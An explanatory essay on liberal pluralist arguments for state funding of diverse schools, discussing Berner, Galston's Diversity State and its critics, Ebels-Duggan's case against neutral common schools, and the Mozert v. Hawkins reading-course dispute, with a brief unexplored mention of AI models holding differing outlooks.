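# Liberal Pluralist Arguments for State-Funded Diverse Schools, and Whether They Extend to AI Models

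## What do educational pluralists want the state to do?

Under educational pluralism, the state pays for many kinds of schools, whether religious, secular or built around a teaching method such as Montessori. It holds them all to common academic standards but need not run them itself. In *The Three Pillars of Educational Pluralism*, a paper for the Canadian think tank Cardus, Joanna DeJong VanHof (2025) traces the approach to the Netherlands and Belgium and credits Charles Glenn, of Boston University, with bringing the term into use.

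Ashley Rogers Berner, who directs the Johns Hopkins Institute for Education Policy, is a prominent American advocate of educational pluralism. She names William Galston as her favourite contemporary theorist. Galston is a political philosopher who objects, in his book *Liberal Pluralism*, to ranking individual autonomy above every other good. Liberal pluralism is a theory of the state, while educational pluralism is a plan for schools, and a person can hold either without the other. The theory is general enough to also raise the newer question of whether a state should tolerate, or even pay for, AI models with differing moral and political outlooks.

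People who want all children in one kind of school object to the plan's state funding for different kinds, and people who want a free market in schools object to its standards.

### What the word "public" leaves open

When Americans say "public school," they usually mean one that the government runs, pays for and oversees. But many countries decide separately who runs a school, who pays for it, who chooses what pupils learn, and who checks the results.

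International statistics classify schools as public or private only by who runs them. The GEM Report, UNESCO's regular survey of education worldwide, explains in *It is time to break the myth that state and non-state actors* (2022) that UNESCO's statisticians call a school private if a private body controls and manages it, for profit or not. Because "private" suggests fees and exclusivity, "non-state school" is a better name for a school run by a church, charity, association, foundation or company, whoever pays for it. A common school, which Americans know as a district school, is a publicly run school meant to educate children of all backgrounds together under one approach.

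In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, governments supplied on average 58% of the funding for private upper secondary schools (OECD, 2024). The OECD calls a private school "government-dependent" if at least half its core funding comes from government or if government pays its teachers. It cautions that the term describes only how a school is funded, not how closely the state directs or regulates it.

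Ownership does not determine how much control a school has over its teaching either. In a 2022 OECD survey of principals, private schools had more freedom over staff, resources and curriculum than public schools in the vast majority of school systems. The gap was smallest in the Netherlands, where public schools have a great deal of autonomy, and in Belgium and Korea, where private schools have little.

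A state can let others run a school and still oversee it. The GEM Report notes that in South Africa's Western Cape, the government had private actors turn round public schools while it managed the contract as regulator. In British Columbia, a non-state school in the province's "Group 1" must have a full external evaluation at least every six years and an inspection at least every two, under the Government of British Columbia's *Classification of Independent Schools*.

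The line between public and private schools is especially hard to draw in the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands' *Public-authority and private schools* distinguishes publicly run schools from privately run ones, but the Dutch Inspectorate of Education's *The Dutch educational system* describes all Dutch schools as having private non-profit governing bodies, state money and duties under public law. American charter schools are similarly hard to classify, because private organisations may manage them but Americans commonly call them public.

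Part of the argument about educational pluralism is therefore about which schools may be called "public". Joel Westheimer (2019), in *NEPC Review*, a series of critical reviews of education policy reports, summarised Berner's proposal as expanding the definition of a "public" school to include private and religious ones. That is a fair description, and Berner would accept it. She claims that a Catholic school which takes state money, teaches the required material and submits to the state's checks is providing public education.

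### Four things a state can grant

A state can grant four things to a school or family that dissents from the common school. They rise in cost to the public.

Permission means that the state lets the school exist and lets parents meet their legal duty to educate their children by sending them there. The standard American example is *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925). The Supreme Court ruled against an Oregon law and upheld the right of Catholic schools to operate, but it did not grant them public funding. Berner (2019), in *The Case for Educational Pluralism in the U.S.*, points out that the same opinion left intact the state's power to inspect all schools and to require studies essential to citizenship.

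Exemption means the state keeps a rule in place but excuses people who object to it. Greek schools, for instance, promote a religious standpoint, but families have a right to opt out.

Funding means that the state pays part of the cost. British Columbia gives some non-state schools 50% or 35% of what the local public schools receive per pupil. The Government of British Columbia's *Independent school funding* requires these schools to have a non-profit operator, certified teachers, and a program that meets the provincial curriculum's learning outcomes.

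Equal funding means that the state pays non-state schools on the same terms as its own. The usual example is Article 23 of the Dutch constitution, which requires the state to finance qualifying private primary schools "according to the same standards as public-authority schools" (English text from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), *Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*).

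Most disputes concern the step from one of these grants to the next. Permission is seldom the issue, since hardly anyone in a liberal democracy now proposes to close every religious school. Exemption was the issue in Quebec, which in 2008 required all schools to teach a set course on ethics and religious culture and refused to let dissenting schools cover the same material in their own courses. Loyola, a Catholic high school, sued, and the Supreme Court of Canada sided with it in 2015. Ontario allows independent schools but does not fund them. Alberta funds several types of non-state school but at different rates, so it has not taken the further step to equality.

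An argument for one of the four things pluralists ask of the state may be too weak to justify the next. A parent can have an excellent case against being forced to use the common school and still have no case for making other taxpayers fund an alternative. Getting more from the state also doesn't always leave a school better off by its own standards, because money comes with conditions. A school that is only permitted to operate may have more freedom than one with full funding, and DeJong VanHof observes that some independent schools may turn funding down because they judge the compromise too great.

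### Common schools, markets and pluralism

Berner, who advocates pluralism, sorts views about how to organise schooling into three models: state control, individual rights and pluralism. Her scheme presents her own view as the middle position, though she concedes that all three positions are more nuanced than her sketch. The scheme is still useful because each model answers the four questions differently.

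Defenders of the common school want the state to deliver public education itself. They fear that without common schools a mixed population will split into separate and perhaps hostile groups, and they hope that shared schooling will build civic unity across lines of belief, ethnicity and race. Berner traces the American version to Horace Mann, the Massachusetts education official of the 1830s and 1840s. The later defenders she names include the political theorist Amy Gutmann, who wants public schools to foster secular habits of democratic deliberation that are compatible with many religions, and Meira Levinson of Harvard. Levinson goes further and argues that developing children's autonomy justifies measures that appear to violate freedom and choice. A uniform system can also be religious, as in Jordan, where schools provide Islamic education. Mexico and Uruguay claim that their uniform systems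 are ideologically neutral.

Supporters of a market in schools would leave the decision to parents. DeJong VanHof credits the economist Milton Friedman with popularising the phrase "school choice" for this view. Its supporters usually favour vouchers, which are public money that parents can spend on private tuition, and education savings accounts, which families can also use for tutoring or materials. They fear that a state which runs the schools will control what people may believe, and they expect schools to improve when families can leave. They disagree about how much government to keep. Some reject subsidies outright, while others want the state to check little beyond ventilation and physical safety. The legal scholar Michael McConnell wants the state to secure literacy, numeracy and "perhaps minimal civic responsibility as well". Berner also places Howard Fuller, a civil rights activist,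 in this group. Fuller wants the state to fund families of colour to create and regulate their own schools, arguing that the state has been an instrument of white supremacy.

Educational pluralists want the state to support a variety of schools, as market advocates do, and to hold them to common standards, as common-school advocates do. They argue that no school is neutral, since every school conveys some view of meaning and the good life, openly or not, so the state should support schools with different views. They also argue that education is a common good as well as a private one. Other people's children will be one's fellow voters and workers, so pluralists think the public has an interest in what those children know and that every funded school should meet a shared academic standard. They also want churches, charities and associations to run schools, as institutions that stand between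 the individual and the state.

The table arranges Berner's three models by the four questions. Her account of who controls content in common schools describes American practice.

| | Common school | Market in schools | Educational pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs schools? | The state | Mainly private bodies; on some views the state runs none | The state and civil society |
| Who pays? | The state, for its own schools | The state or private donors; the money follows the child | The state, for every school that meets its conditions |
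| Who decides what pupils learn? | District, school or even individual teacher | Parents and schools | Schools set their ethos; the state often sets shared content |
| Who checks results? | The state | Parents, by enrolling or leaving; the state checks basics | The state |

The row on content is surprising because Americans tend to think of their system as uniform. Its structure is uniform, but what pupils study differs a good deal from place to place. Berner, in *Why 'School Choice' is a Strange Term*, says that pluralism would make schools differ more and the content of lessons differ less. Her favourite example is the Netherlands, which funds creationist schools but requires their pupils to show on national exams that they understand the theory of evolution.

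That example depends on separating a school's ethos from its academic content. The school keeps its rituals, moral vocabulary and religious teaching, and the state sets some or all of the syllabus. The whole pluralist plan depends on being able to separate the two, and the Quebec case shows how hard that can be. The province regarded its course as neutral information about religions, but many religious schools thought that presenting the sacred within a secular framework already meant taking a side. Berner acknowledges the tension, since the state wants competence from every school but must not undermine a school's distinctive culture to get it.

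Arizona and Indiana illustrate how pluralism differs from the market model. Both states widened choice by helping families attend private schools, but only Indiana came close to what Berner means by pluralism. When Berner surveyed American programs in 2019, Indiana required private schools to give the state's annual exams, published the results, and gave each school in its scholarship program a letter grade that affected how many more scholarship pupils it could take. None of Arizona's three tax-credit schemes, which support private-school scholarships through tax relief for donors, required any academic test or report.

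She also objects that the phrase "school choice" concedes too much. American campaigners for choice treat the district school as the norm and ask for individual exceptions, whereas a pluralist system is designed to include different kinds of school. Privatisation is different from both. DeJong VanHof uses the word for a process in which private providers take on more of the work of education, often because state schooling is poor or absent. This process by itself guarantees neither access for poor families nor any public check on quality.

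People can accept part of the pluralist plan without being pluralists. UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report 2021/2* (2021) accepts that publicly funded education need not be publicly provided, but insists that governments treat all schools as one system and address the disparities among them. This is close to the structure pluralists want, but the report is much more concerned with inequality and does not rest on a theory of conscience or the good life.

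### Four arguments with different premises

Pluralists defend their plan with four main arguments:

- Galston argues that genuine goods are many and have no single ranking valid for everyone, and that families and churches hold authority which the state did not give them, so a liberal state (his "Diversity State") should make room for different ways of life unless it can show a sufficient public reason not to.
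- The argument from conscience is that a state which compels children to attend school, and offers only one kind, forces some parents to act against their religious or moral convictions.
- The argument from public justification is that state power needs reasons which all reasonable citizens can accept, and that no such reasons support teaching one contested outlook to every child.
- The argument from practice is that most democracies already fund many kinds of school, which makes the American arrangement the exception in need of a defence.

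One of these arguments can fail while another holds, though people often treat them as the same. A devout Catholic who believes that human goods have one true ranking must reject Galston's premise about value, but can still appeal to freedom of conscience. Someone who argues from public justification need not say whether goods are really plural, because the argument requires only that reasonable people disagree about them. The argument from practice starts from a factual claim, so a new count of the world's school systems could refute it without affecting the philosophical arguments. The arguments also don't all support the same demand on the state. A premise about what the state may not compel leads most directly to permission or exemption, and anyone who uses it to argue for public funding must add a premise about what the state must pay for.

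## What is Galston's Diversity State?

Before publishing *Liberal Pluralism* in 2002, William Galston was issues director for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign and later worked in Bill Clinton's White House. During the Mondale campaign he watched angry Christians mobilise against what they saw as the Democratic Party's secularism. He wanted a defence of liberal democracy that believers and unbelievers could both accept. He debated the book in Washington with Stephen Macedo, a political theorist at Princeton, and Nicholas Wolterstorff, a philosopher of religion at Yale. The transcript, Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom*, contains Galston's summary of his theory and two objections to it.

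Galston distinguished the two parts of "liberal democracy". A state is democratic if the people, or institutions that draw their authority from the people, make its decisions, and it is liberal if those decisions are limited in scope. Even a perfectly democratic vote could not legitimately establish a national church in the United States or close every Catholic school. To explain such limits, Galston proposed the Diversity State, a liberal state whose first aim is to protect legitimate differences among its citizens.

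### Two kinds of liberalism

Liberals disagree about why the state should be limited. Galston's 1995 article "Two Concepts of Liberalism" distinguished two traditions, as Vaughn Bryan Baltzly recounts in *Diversity, Modesty, Liberty* (2009), a doctoral dissertation that Galston supervised. Liberals in the Enlightenment tradition, such as Kant and Mill, think no life is worth much without autonomy. An autonomous person examines the way of life she grew up with and decides for herself whether to keep it. Liberals in the post-Reformation tradition start from the religious conflicts of early modern Europe and want people with opposed beliefs to live side by side. They value liberalism because it stops citizens from killing one another, according to a review of Galston's book in The Christian Century.

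Galston takes the post-Reformation side, which matters for schools. A state that exists to promote autonomy has a reason to change a school that teaches children to accept their parents' faith without question, but a Diversity State does not if the school meets the common minimum. Galston (2002), in *Three Sources of Liberal Pluralism*, gives Judaism as an example of an unchosen way of life. Most Jews were born Jewish, and the commandments bind them whether or not they agree. Living in a society that lets them keep those commandments still matters a great deal to them, and a liberal who values only chosen lives has trouble explaining why it does.

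Baltzly doubts some of Galston's history. He thinks early liberals wanted a workable truce among the particular sects of sixteenth-century northern Europe and had no general theory of how to respond to diversity. He seems right, but Galston's theory doesn't need the historical claim, because it depends on philosophical premises. Daniel Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, also argues that liberals of both kinds must make concessions to escape crippling objections, and that these concessions may blur the line between the two traditions. Galston makes at least one, since he insists that members of any group must have a real chance to leave it.

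### The three premises

The theory rests on three claims, which Galston sets out in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, his sequel to the 2002 book:

1. Value pluralism: some things really are good and others really are bad, but the goods are many, differ in kind, and have no common measure and no complete ranking. No single way of life is best for everyone.
2. Political pluralism: individuals, parents, churches, associations and the state all have authority of their own, and none of them is supreme in every sphere, for every purpose, on every occasion.
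3. Expressive liberty: individuals and groups should be free to live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning and value, within a range of legitimate variation, unless the state can justify a restriction.

Galston takes value pluralism from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It differs from relativism, because a value pluralist thinks that cruelty is bad everywhere. It also rules out moral theories that reduce all goods to a single measure, as utilitarians do with happiness, and theories that rank all goods in a complete hierarchy. Galston's evidence for pluralism is ordinary experience. He quotes Berlin's argument that nobody has an advance guarantee that all true values fit together, so we have to rely on observation, and we see people choosing between "equally ultimate" ends and giving some up. Galston admitted to his Washington audience that this was not a proof, and he thought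 nobody would ever have one.

Political pluralism holds that the authority of families and churches does not come from the state, so they need not adopt the state's principles. Public law shapes these institutions, but Galston thinks it absurd to say that the law creates them, since it no more does so than environmental laws create air and water. For example, a church may refuse to ordain women even though a business may not refuse to hire them.

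Expressive liberty extends religious freedom to other deep convictions. In *Freedom of Conscience*, a lecture at Juniata College, Galston (2004) argues that religion has a special claim to protection because believers regard their faith as central to who they are and experience its demands as commands. Some people hold secular convictions in the same way, so he thinks the state owes those convictions the same respect.

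Galston defined expressive liberty in two ways. In his 2002 book he called it the absence of constraints that stop people, or seriously hinder them, from living by their deepest beliefs, and his example was the Inquisition's treatment of Iberian Jews. In the sequel he called it a presumption in favour of letting people live as they see fit. Nearly everyone can agree that liberty in the first sense is good, but the second definition already puts the burden of proof on the state, which his critics want him to argue for.

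### From the premises to the burden of proof

At the Pew Research Center event, Wolterstorff read out the book's argument from value pluralism to politics. If goods have no single correct ranking, nobody can give all citizens a valid reason to accept any particular one. A policy whose justification depends on such a ranking therefore lacks a rational basis, and a state acts unreasonably if it imposes one way of life on everybody on the ground that it is the best.

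Under political pluralism, the state cannot say that parents and churches only exercise powers it has lent them and may take back. Expressive liberty lets people live by their own convictions unless officials can justify stopping them. Galston calls the resulting policy "maximum feasible accommodation". Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism*, quotes him as saying that a state which follows it will be "parsimonious in specifying binding public principles" and cautious about using them to intervene in private associations.

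The burden of proof is meant to be heavy but possible to meet. In the Juniata lecture, Galston set three conditions for restricting a fundamental liberty such as conscience. The harm the state wants to prevent must be a real threat, the threat must be causally linked to the policy in dispute, and the remedy must restrict the liberty no more than is needed to remove the threat. He compares such presumptions to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless some powerful and unusual reason overrides them.

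### What the state may still insist on

Galston's Diversity State may make and enforce the common rules that people with different ways of life need to live together, even though these rules limit everybody somewhat. It may also act against what Galston considers the great evils of human life, including tyranny, genocide, cruelty, mass starvation and deadly epidemics. He notes that the Supreme Court has upheld a right to sacrifice animals in religious worship, but that nobody thinks this right should extend to human sacrifice. The state may also defend its own existence.

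Galston also denies protection to groups that oppress their own members. A church may govern itself undemocratically, but it may not imprison people who have lost their faith.

The state may also educate citizens. Galston has long campaigned for civic education in schools, and he told the Washington panel that the book did not retreat from that commitment. But he wants such education limited to public essentials, the virtues and skills people need for the economy, society and politics of a diverse country. The most important of these is tolerance, by which he means refusing to use state coercion to impose one's views on others. A tolerant citizen can still tell her neighbours that she thinks they are wrong.

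Galston insists on a precise definition because he thinks a broad one would backfire. If schools teach civics in an aggressively secular way, the parents who object will resist or withdraw, leaving the country less unified than before. In *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*, he adds a reason of principle, which is that a state has to intrude more if it demands more of its citizens. He illustrates this with Rousseau's retelling of Plutarch's story about a Spartan mother with five sons in the army. When a slave tells her that all five are dead, she rebukes him because she wanted to know who won the battle. On hearing that Sparta won, she goes to thank the gods. Only a state that worked hard to weaken family ties could produce citizens like her.

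A state that tolerates an association does not have to help it on equal terms. Galston agrees that the federal government could not order Bob Jones University to drop its views on racial separation, but that it was entitled to refuse the university a tax exemption because of them.

### Two cases from the Supreme Court

Galston tests his principles against American constitutional cases, two of which concern schools. One is *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, the 1925 ruling that protected Catholic schools from an Oregon law requiring nearly all children between eight and sixteen to attend public schools. Voters had passed the law by ballot initiative. The Court denied that a state has any general power to "standardize its children" by forcing them to be taught only by public teachers.

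Galston draws two propositions from *Pierce* and from two related cases on German-language teaching and Amish schooling. The first is that parents and the state divide authority over education. The state may require schooling and set some minimum content, while parents have a wide choice of how to meet the requirement. The second is that a liberal state may not do certain things even to form good citizens. On his theory, Oregon could not argue that common schooling belongs to the one best way of life, because no single way of life is best. It could argue that common schooling makes better citizens, but it would then have to show that Catholic schools posed a real threat and that nothing milder than closing them would work. Oregon would have struggled to show this, since it could inspect those schools and require them to teach civics.

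*West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) concerned a compulsory flag salute. Three years earlier, in *Minersville v. Gobitis*, the Court had ruled with one dissent that a Pennsylvania school board could require Jehovah's Witnesses to salute, though they regarded it as idolatry. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that national security depends on national unity, that unity depends on shared sentiment, and that a school ritual might foster that sentiment. He concluded that because courts could not prove the ritual would fail, they should leave the matter to legislatures. Galston objects that Frankfurter gave religious conscience almost no weight after promising it every possible leeway.

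In *Barnette* the Court reversed itself by six votes to three, and three of the six had been in the *Gobitis* majority. Justice Jackson accepted that a state may teach patriotism but denied that it may force a child to declare a belief, especially when nobody had claimed that a child's silence during the salute created any danger. Galston thinks the compulsory salute failed all three of his conditions. He also thinks forcing people to affirm what they do not believe is worse than forbidding something their faith requires, so the state needs an even stronger reason to do it.

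The theory explains both cases clearly and attractively, but neither is a hard test of it. Macedo pointed out that hardly anyone now wants to overturn *Pierce*, and a judge can reach the result in either case without relying on Berlin's pluralism. Galston's own example of a dispute in which the presumption does "real work" is *Mozert v. Hawkins*. He thinks Tennessee's public schools should have accommodated the fundamentalist parents, while Macedo thinks they should not have.

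### Does value pluralism support the presumption?

Macedo agreed with much of the book, but at the Pew Research Center event he criticized its step from value pluralism to accommodation. He argued that almost everyone in American debates about schools is already a value pluralist, because they accept that parents, children and the state all have legitimate claims. But value pluralism doesn't determine how much weight each claim should get. In his view, someone who thinks these conflicts are complex should settle them one at a time, whereas Galston presumes in favor of diversity in all of them. Macedo added that Berlin had developed value pluralism in opposition to Nazism and Communism, whose leaders killed for the sake of a perfect society, and that it is much less useful in an argument about vouchers.

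Wolterstorff made the same point by asking why Galston limits expressive liberty only for the sake of civic unity and individual security. Governments stop landowners from draining wetlands, although draining a wetland threatens neither. If the state may restrict liberty to save a wetland, value pluralism alone does not explain why it may not do so to make everybody autonomous or to spread a religion.

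Richard Arneson (2009), in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, agrees that we cannot derive a presumption of liberty from the existence of many incommensurable goods. Leslie Green, reviewing *Liberal Pluralism* for Notre Dame, objects instead that a rebuttable presumption against coercion follows from most plausible theories of value. Mill, a utilitarian, defended toleration of Mormon polygamy. If a utilitarian can reach the same presumption, value pluralism adds little to the case for it. Green also notes that value pluralists deny only that all goods can be ranked. Some can be, and those may include the goods that matter most when we compare political institutions.

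Galston replied that value pluralism works in politics as a principle of "rebuttal or preclusion". If a government's defence of a policy assumes that value pluralism is false, a value pluralist can reject that defence. This answers part of Wolterstorff's question. A government cannot justify spreading a religion by claiming that it leads to the highest good, or justify promoting autonomy by claiming that only examined lives are worth living.

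But most governments instead defend schools and flag salutes as ways to make capable and loyal citizens, and a value pluralist can accept that citizenship is one good among many. Preclusion doesn't help Galston against that argument, so he has to rely on the burden of proof. He has to base that burden on political pluralism and expressive liberty, which need their own defence. Macedo and Wolterstorff are therefore right about the derivation, though the presumption itself may still be sound. Galston told the panel that he was open to the charge of failing to get from the abstract theory to particular policies. In the sequel he admitted that *Liberal Pluralism* had not given its three principles an adequate philosophical justification.

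Baltzly adds an objection that he credits mainly to the political philosopher John Gray. If goods are plural, some illiberal societies must embody real goods too, and a pluralist should accept those societies as legitimate. According to Green, Galston answers that people may choose a constricted life for themselves but may not force others into it or prevent them from leaving. That explains why a pluralist might care about freedom from coercion, but it does not show that every decent society must put that freedom first. In the sequel, Galston accepts that, among constitutions that secure public order and prevent the great evils, no ordering of values is rationally preferable to all others. This seems to allow decent constitutions to rank expressive liberty lower than he does.

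### Does the presumption decide too much or too little?

Macedo thought the presumption would cut short too many public debates. Galston had cited the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a federal law that made government justify substantial burdens on religious practice, and he wanted to extend the same deference to cultural groups. Macedo predicted chaos if courts took so broad a rule seriously, though he doubted they ever would. Churches that wanted to expand could defy zoning rules, and so could every other group with a way of life. He compared the result to the *Lochner* era, when courts used a presumption in favour of economic liberty to obstruct regulation. Melissa Rogers of the Pew Forum, speaking from the audience, replied that the Act exempted individual believers from laws that stayed in force for everyone else. Her reply covers only religious claims under that Act, so it does not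 address Macedo's worry about what would happen if every cultural group could ask for exemptions.

Baltzly makes the opposite complaint, that the presumption often gives no answer. Suppose some parents want a public school to teach intelligent design in biology and others object. Under Galston's theory, parents and the state both have an interest in the children's education, but the theory does not settle whose interest should prevail.

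Macedo and Baltzly are thinking of different situations. A presumption against interference can guide a state deciding whether to leave a group alone, but not a public school that must teach everyone the same biology course, because nothing the school could do would leave everyone alone. To solve this, Baltzly would let families take public money to schools of their choice, but he concedes that the state would still have to approve the schools.

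Baltzly also thinks that Galston's philosophy is in tension with his politics. Galston calls his theory "comprehensive", John Rawls's term for a view that connects politics to wider claims about morality and human life. Baltzly expects a state with an official view of the good to interfere more with associations that reject it. This is the weakest of his objections, because Galston's comprehensive view includes a strong claim about the limits of state power, and a government that believed it would have a reason not to interfere.

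### Believers in one highest good

Wolterstorff shared most of Galston's political conclusions but thought Galston's argument for them would persuade few Americans. He found it preposterous that anyone could rank every good for every person in all circumstances. But much of Judaism, Christianity and Islam teaches that everyone has the same highest good, a right relationship with God. Believers who accept this must reject value pluralism, and they might be a majority of Americans.

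Galston replied first by citing the sociologist Alan Wolfe, who found that 70 to 80 per cent of people, when asked to choose, say there are many paths to God rather than that theirs is the only one. Wolterstorff doubted that the question had been precise enough. Saying that many paths lead to God still implies that everyone ought to reach God, and he expected huge numbers of believers to object if told that for some people the nation might rightly matter more than God. Galston also argued that any living religion contains many goods and principles, which is why its members argue about what God requires. That may well be true, but believers can disagree about how to please God while agreeing that nothing matters more.

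Galston's better reply is that citizens need not accept a theory to live under institutions it supports. Philosophers may defend liberal democracy by appeal to value pluralism while the public defends it in other ways. Baltzly compares this to Plato's "noble lie", since philosophers would seem to be offering the public arguments they do not believe. But nothing in the theory requires concealment. Galston thinks a state's founders may openly declare what they believe to be true, as long as they force nobody to agree. He observes that immigrants who become American citizens declare their loyalty to the Constitution and not to the Declaration of Independence, where the founders stated their philosophy.

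Believers can also reach the same political conclusions from their own premises. Christopher Eberle, a philosopher in the Washington audience, noted that a person may support religious freedom because of what she thinks God wants. Wolterstorff suspected that no single argument for pluralism would persuade everyone.

### Leading one's own life and leading another's

Most of Galston's argument concerns people who want to live by their own convictions, but schooling involves parents who want to shape someone else's life. Green argues that Galston moves between these two cases too easily. Deciding to leave school is different from taking another person out of school. Galston treats the ritual circumcision of infants as a straightforward case of religious freedom, and Green replies that having part of one's own body removed is different from having it done to somebody else.

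Galston also argues that parents should have authority because, on average, they understand their children better than officials do. Green replies that this, if true, would justify parental authority whether or not goods are plural. He also doubts that it is true in the cases that matter most, such as when religious parents have a sceptical child. Expressive liberty gives parents a strong claim to practise their faith and some claim to pass it on, but a claim to control a child's whole education needs another premise about who the child's life belongs to.

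Green also points out that religious groups usually want more than to be left alone. They ask for tax credits for their schools and for teachers free of significant regulation. Galston considers a state tolerant if it refrains from coercive prohibition, which it can do without granting either request.

### Confidence in American institutions

These disputes rest on a disagreement about how fragile liberal democracy is. In his law review article, Galston agrees with Macedo that citizens are "made, not born". But he thinks the United States can safely tolerate groups whose teachings conflict with its principles, because its institutions have great power to assimilate them.

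Galston's main evidence is the history of American Catholics. Nineteenth-century Protestants said that Catholics owed allegiance to a foreign power and could never become good democrats. Galston grants that the charge had some truth, since popes kept issuing encyclicals against liberal democracy. But Catholics became loyal citizens and skilled democratic politicians. He thinks fears about Protestant fundamentalists are similarly exaggerated. He cites the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, who found that fundamentalist churches teach political skills to people with little money or education.

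Macedo thought Galston conceded a lot in this reply. If the country depends on assimilation, he and Galston disagree only about how to bring it about, and public schools may have helped. Macedo said that nineteenth-century Protestants sent Catholics to common schools because they believed Catholics could assimilate. The history alone doesn't show whether public schools helped, because the United States had both a large public school system and a large Catholic one while Catholics were assimilating.

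Galston also cited early research suggesting that Catholic schools did better than typical public schools at civic education. Macedo called that example too easy. If Catholic schools serve public purposes better, nobody has to choose between diversity and citizenship. The presumption matters only where a school is worse for citizenship and the state has to decide whether to tolerate it.

The journalist Jonathan Rauch asked whether liberal pluralism was a luxury for countries lucky enough to be large, already diverse and used to immigration. Galston answered that to some extent it is, though he thought many European states had worsened their own position by defining citizenship by ethnicity or history.

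## Can one kind of school respect every family's conscience?

Galston wants a state to justify each restriction it places on people's ways of life. Common schools are hard to justify by this standard, because the law makes children attend and the state decides what they are taught there about how to live. Kyla Ebels-Duggan, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Moral Education in the Liberal State* (2013) that no single approach to schooling can be fair to everyone. She starts from political liberalism rather than Galston's value pluralism. Political liberalism, a view associated with John Rawls, holds that citizens who disagree about the good should use state power only in ways they can justify to one another. Most political liberals favour common schools, and some would make them compulsory. Ebels-Duggan thinks their own principles count against common schools, though she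 admits that a reader who dislikes this conclusion may prefer to give up political liberalism.

### What counts as a justification

Political liberals owe public justification only to reasonable citizens. Ebels-Duggan uses "reasonable" to describe a moral attitude, not a level of intelligence. Reasonable citizens want to live with others on terms the others can also accept, and they recognise that some of them hold different convictions. She borrows Rawls's phrase "civic friendship" for the relationship these citizens hope to have. Someone can be reasonable in this sense and still hold religious beliefs that most of her neighbours find bizarre.

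Rawls and most of his followers ask citizens to set aside their religious and philosophical convictions when they argue about basic laws. Ebels-Duggan instead proposes that the justification for a policy must be compatible with the truth of every worldview that reasonable citizens hold. A law that makes sense only if some god exists would fail this test, even if its supporters never mentioned Lutheran or Sunni doctrine, because an atheist could accept their case only by giving up atheism. But citizens may appeal to a religious value if the others happen to share it.

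Someone defending a policy can therefore answer an objection either by showing that no reasonable person would raise it or by justifying the policy in terms the objectors could accept without giving up their convictions.

This matters for schools because most parents believe they have a duty to teach their children what is worth valuing. If a parent thinks that sending her child to certain lessons would break that duty, she cannot regard the lessons as justified without giving up her convictions. Ebels-Duggan objects that the state requires this parent to do something she believes is wrong. Ebels-Duggan does not ask the state to ensure that every faith keeps the same number of followers.

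### Four kinds of school

Ebels-Duggan describes four ways in which a school might treat the worldviews of its pupils' parents:

1. It teaches only the parents' worldview and hides the others.
2. It teaches about many ways of life but treats the parents' worldview as true or best.
3. It presents many worldviews, including the parents' own, in a neutral way.
4. It advocates a single worldview that the state has chosen.

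The fourth model cannot be justified to parents who reject the state's choice. The first leaves children ignorant of the people they will share a country with, and Ebels-Duggan thinks no parent who values civic friendship would want it. She favours the second, but a state cannot run one such school for everybody, because a school that treats Catholicism as true follows the second model for its Catholic pupils and the fourth for the rest. That leaves the third as the only plausible model for a common school, and she argues that nobody can carry it out.

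### The pacifist family and the careers lesson

Ebels-Duggan's example is a lesson about careers. Most people think children should choose work that suits them, so a teacher can describe nursing, farming and engineering side by side without offending anyone. But suppose she adds the army, and some pupils come from pacifist families. If she tells the class that becoming a soldier is wrong, she takes the pacifists' side. If she lists soldiering with the other jobs and tells pupils to follow their own preferences, she treats it as permissible, though this may look neutral. Pacifists think joining an army is morally forbidden, so a lesson that presents it as optional can be correct only if pacifism is false. Ebels-Duggan suggests that readers who are not pacifists substitute a career they consider immoral.

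Leaving out the army might not help. Ebels-Duggan cites Wolterstorff's observation that a school can teach by its silence that an issue is unimportant, and pacifists think the wrongness of war matters a great deal.

Nearly everyone agrees that some choices are matters of taste and others are not, but people disagree about which are which. This disagreement is itself a moral one, so a teacher cannot avoid it by treating every disputed matter as a personal choice.

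The teacher could instead tell the class that some people think soldiering is wrong and others think it honourable. Ebels-Duggan grants that presenting views even-handedly is different from holding that they are equally correct or worth choosing. She calls the second position substantive neutrality, and it is as controversial as any creed, since pacifists, Catholics and convinced atheists all reject it. But she doubts that young children can distinguish even-handed presentation from substantive neutrality. They would have to understand that the teacher is talking as if all the options had equal merit without believing that they do. Good teaching makes this harder, because schools rightly ask pupils to look for what is attractive in other people's views.

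Lessons also convey contested messages about whether religious questions are settled or open, and about how much they matter. Some parents think that choosing a faith is the most important decision in life, while others think it matters very little. Ebels-Duggan sees no way for a school to stay neutral on all of these questions at once, and concludes that a school which tries to follow the third model ends up following the fourth. She also rejects hiring teachers with different worldviews and letting each argue for their own, because some parents would think that this jumble of views failed to meet their obligations to their children.

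The pacifist example establishes the distinction convincingly. She also claims that schools cannot respect this distinction in practice. That claim depends on what children infer from lessons, and she supports it by reasoning about children's abilities, not with classroom studies.

### The reading course in Hawkins County

The parents in *Mozert v. Hawkins*, the Tennessee case that divided Galston and Macedo, made a complaint much like hers. In the early 1980s the Hawkins County school board adopted a series of reading books from the publisher Holt, both to teach reading and to show children various ways of life and develop their virtues as citizens. Every pupil in grades one to eight had to use the books. A group of Christian parents said their religion forbade letting their children take the course, and they asked for the children to miss it while staying in public school for everything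 else.

Federal trial judge Thomas Hull ruled on 24 October 1986 that the schools must let these families opt out (Education Week, 1986). Some praised the decision as a victory for parental rights and religious freedom, while others thought it would disrupt public education. The county appealed, and a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel overturned the ruling on 24 August 1987 in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Bd. of Educ.* (1987).

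Chief Judge Lively, who wrote the main opinion, treated the dispute as one about exposure, since the children would read about beliefs that conflicted with their own but nobody was making them profess those beliefs. The parents had also complained that the books lacked balance. They counted 47 stories that referred to religions or grew out of them, of which three were Christian and none was Protestant. Lively replied that balance "lies in the eye of the beholder". Ebels-Duggan thinks this may count in the parents' favour, because if reasonable people disagree about what is balanced, the state has a reason to support more than one approach.

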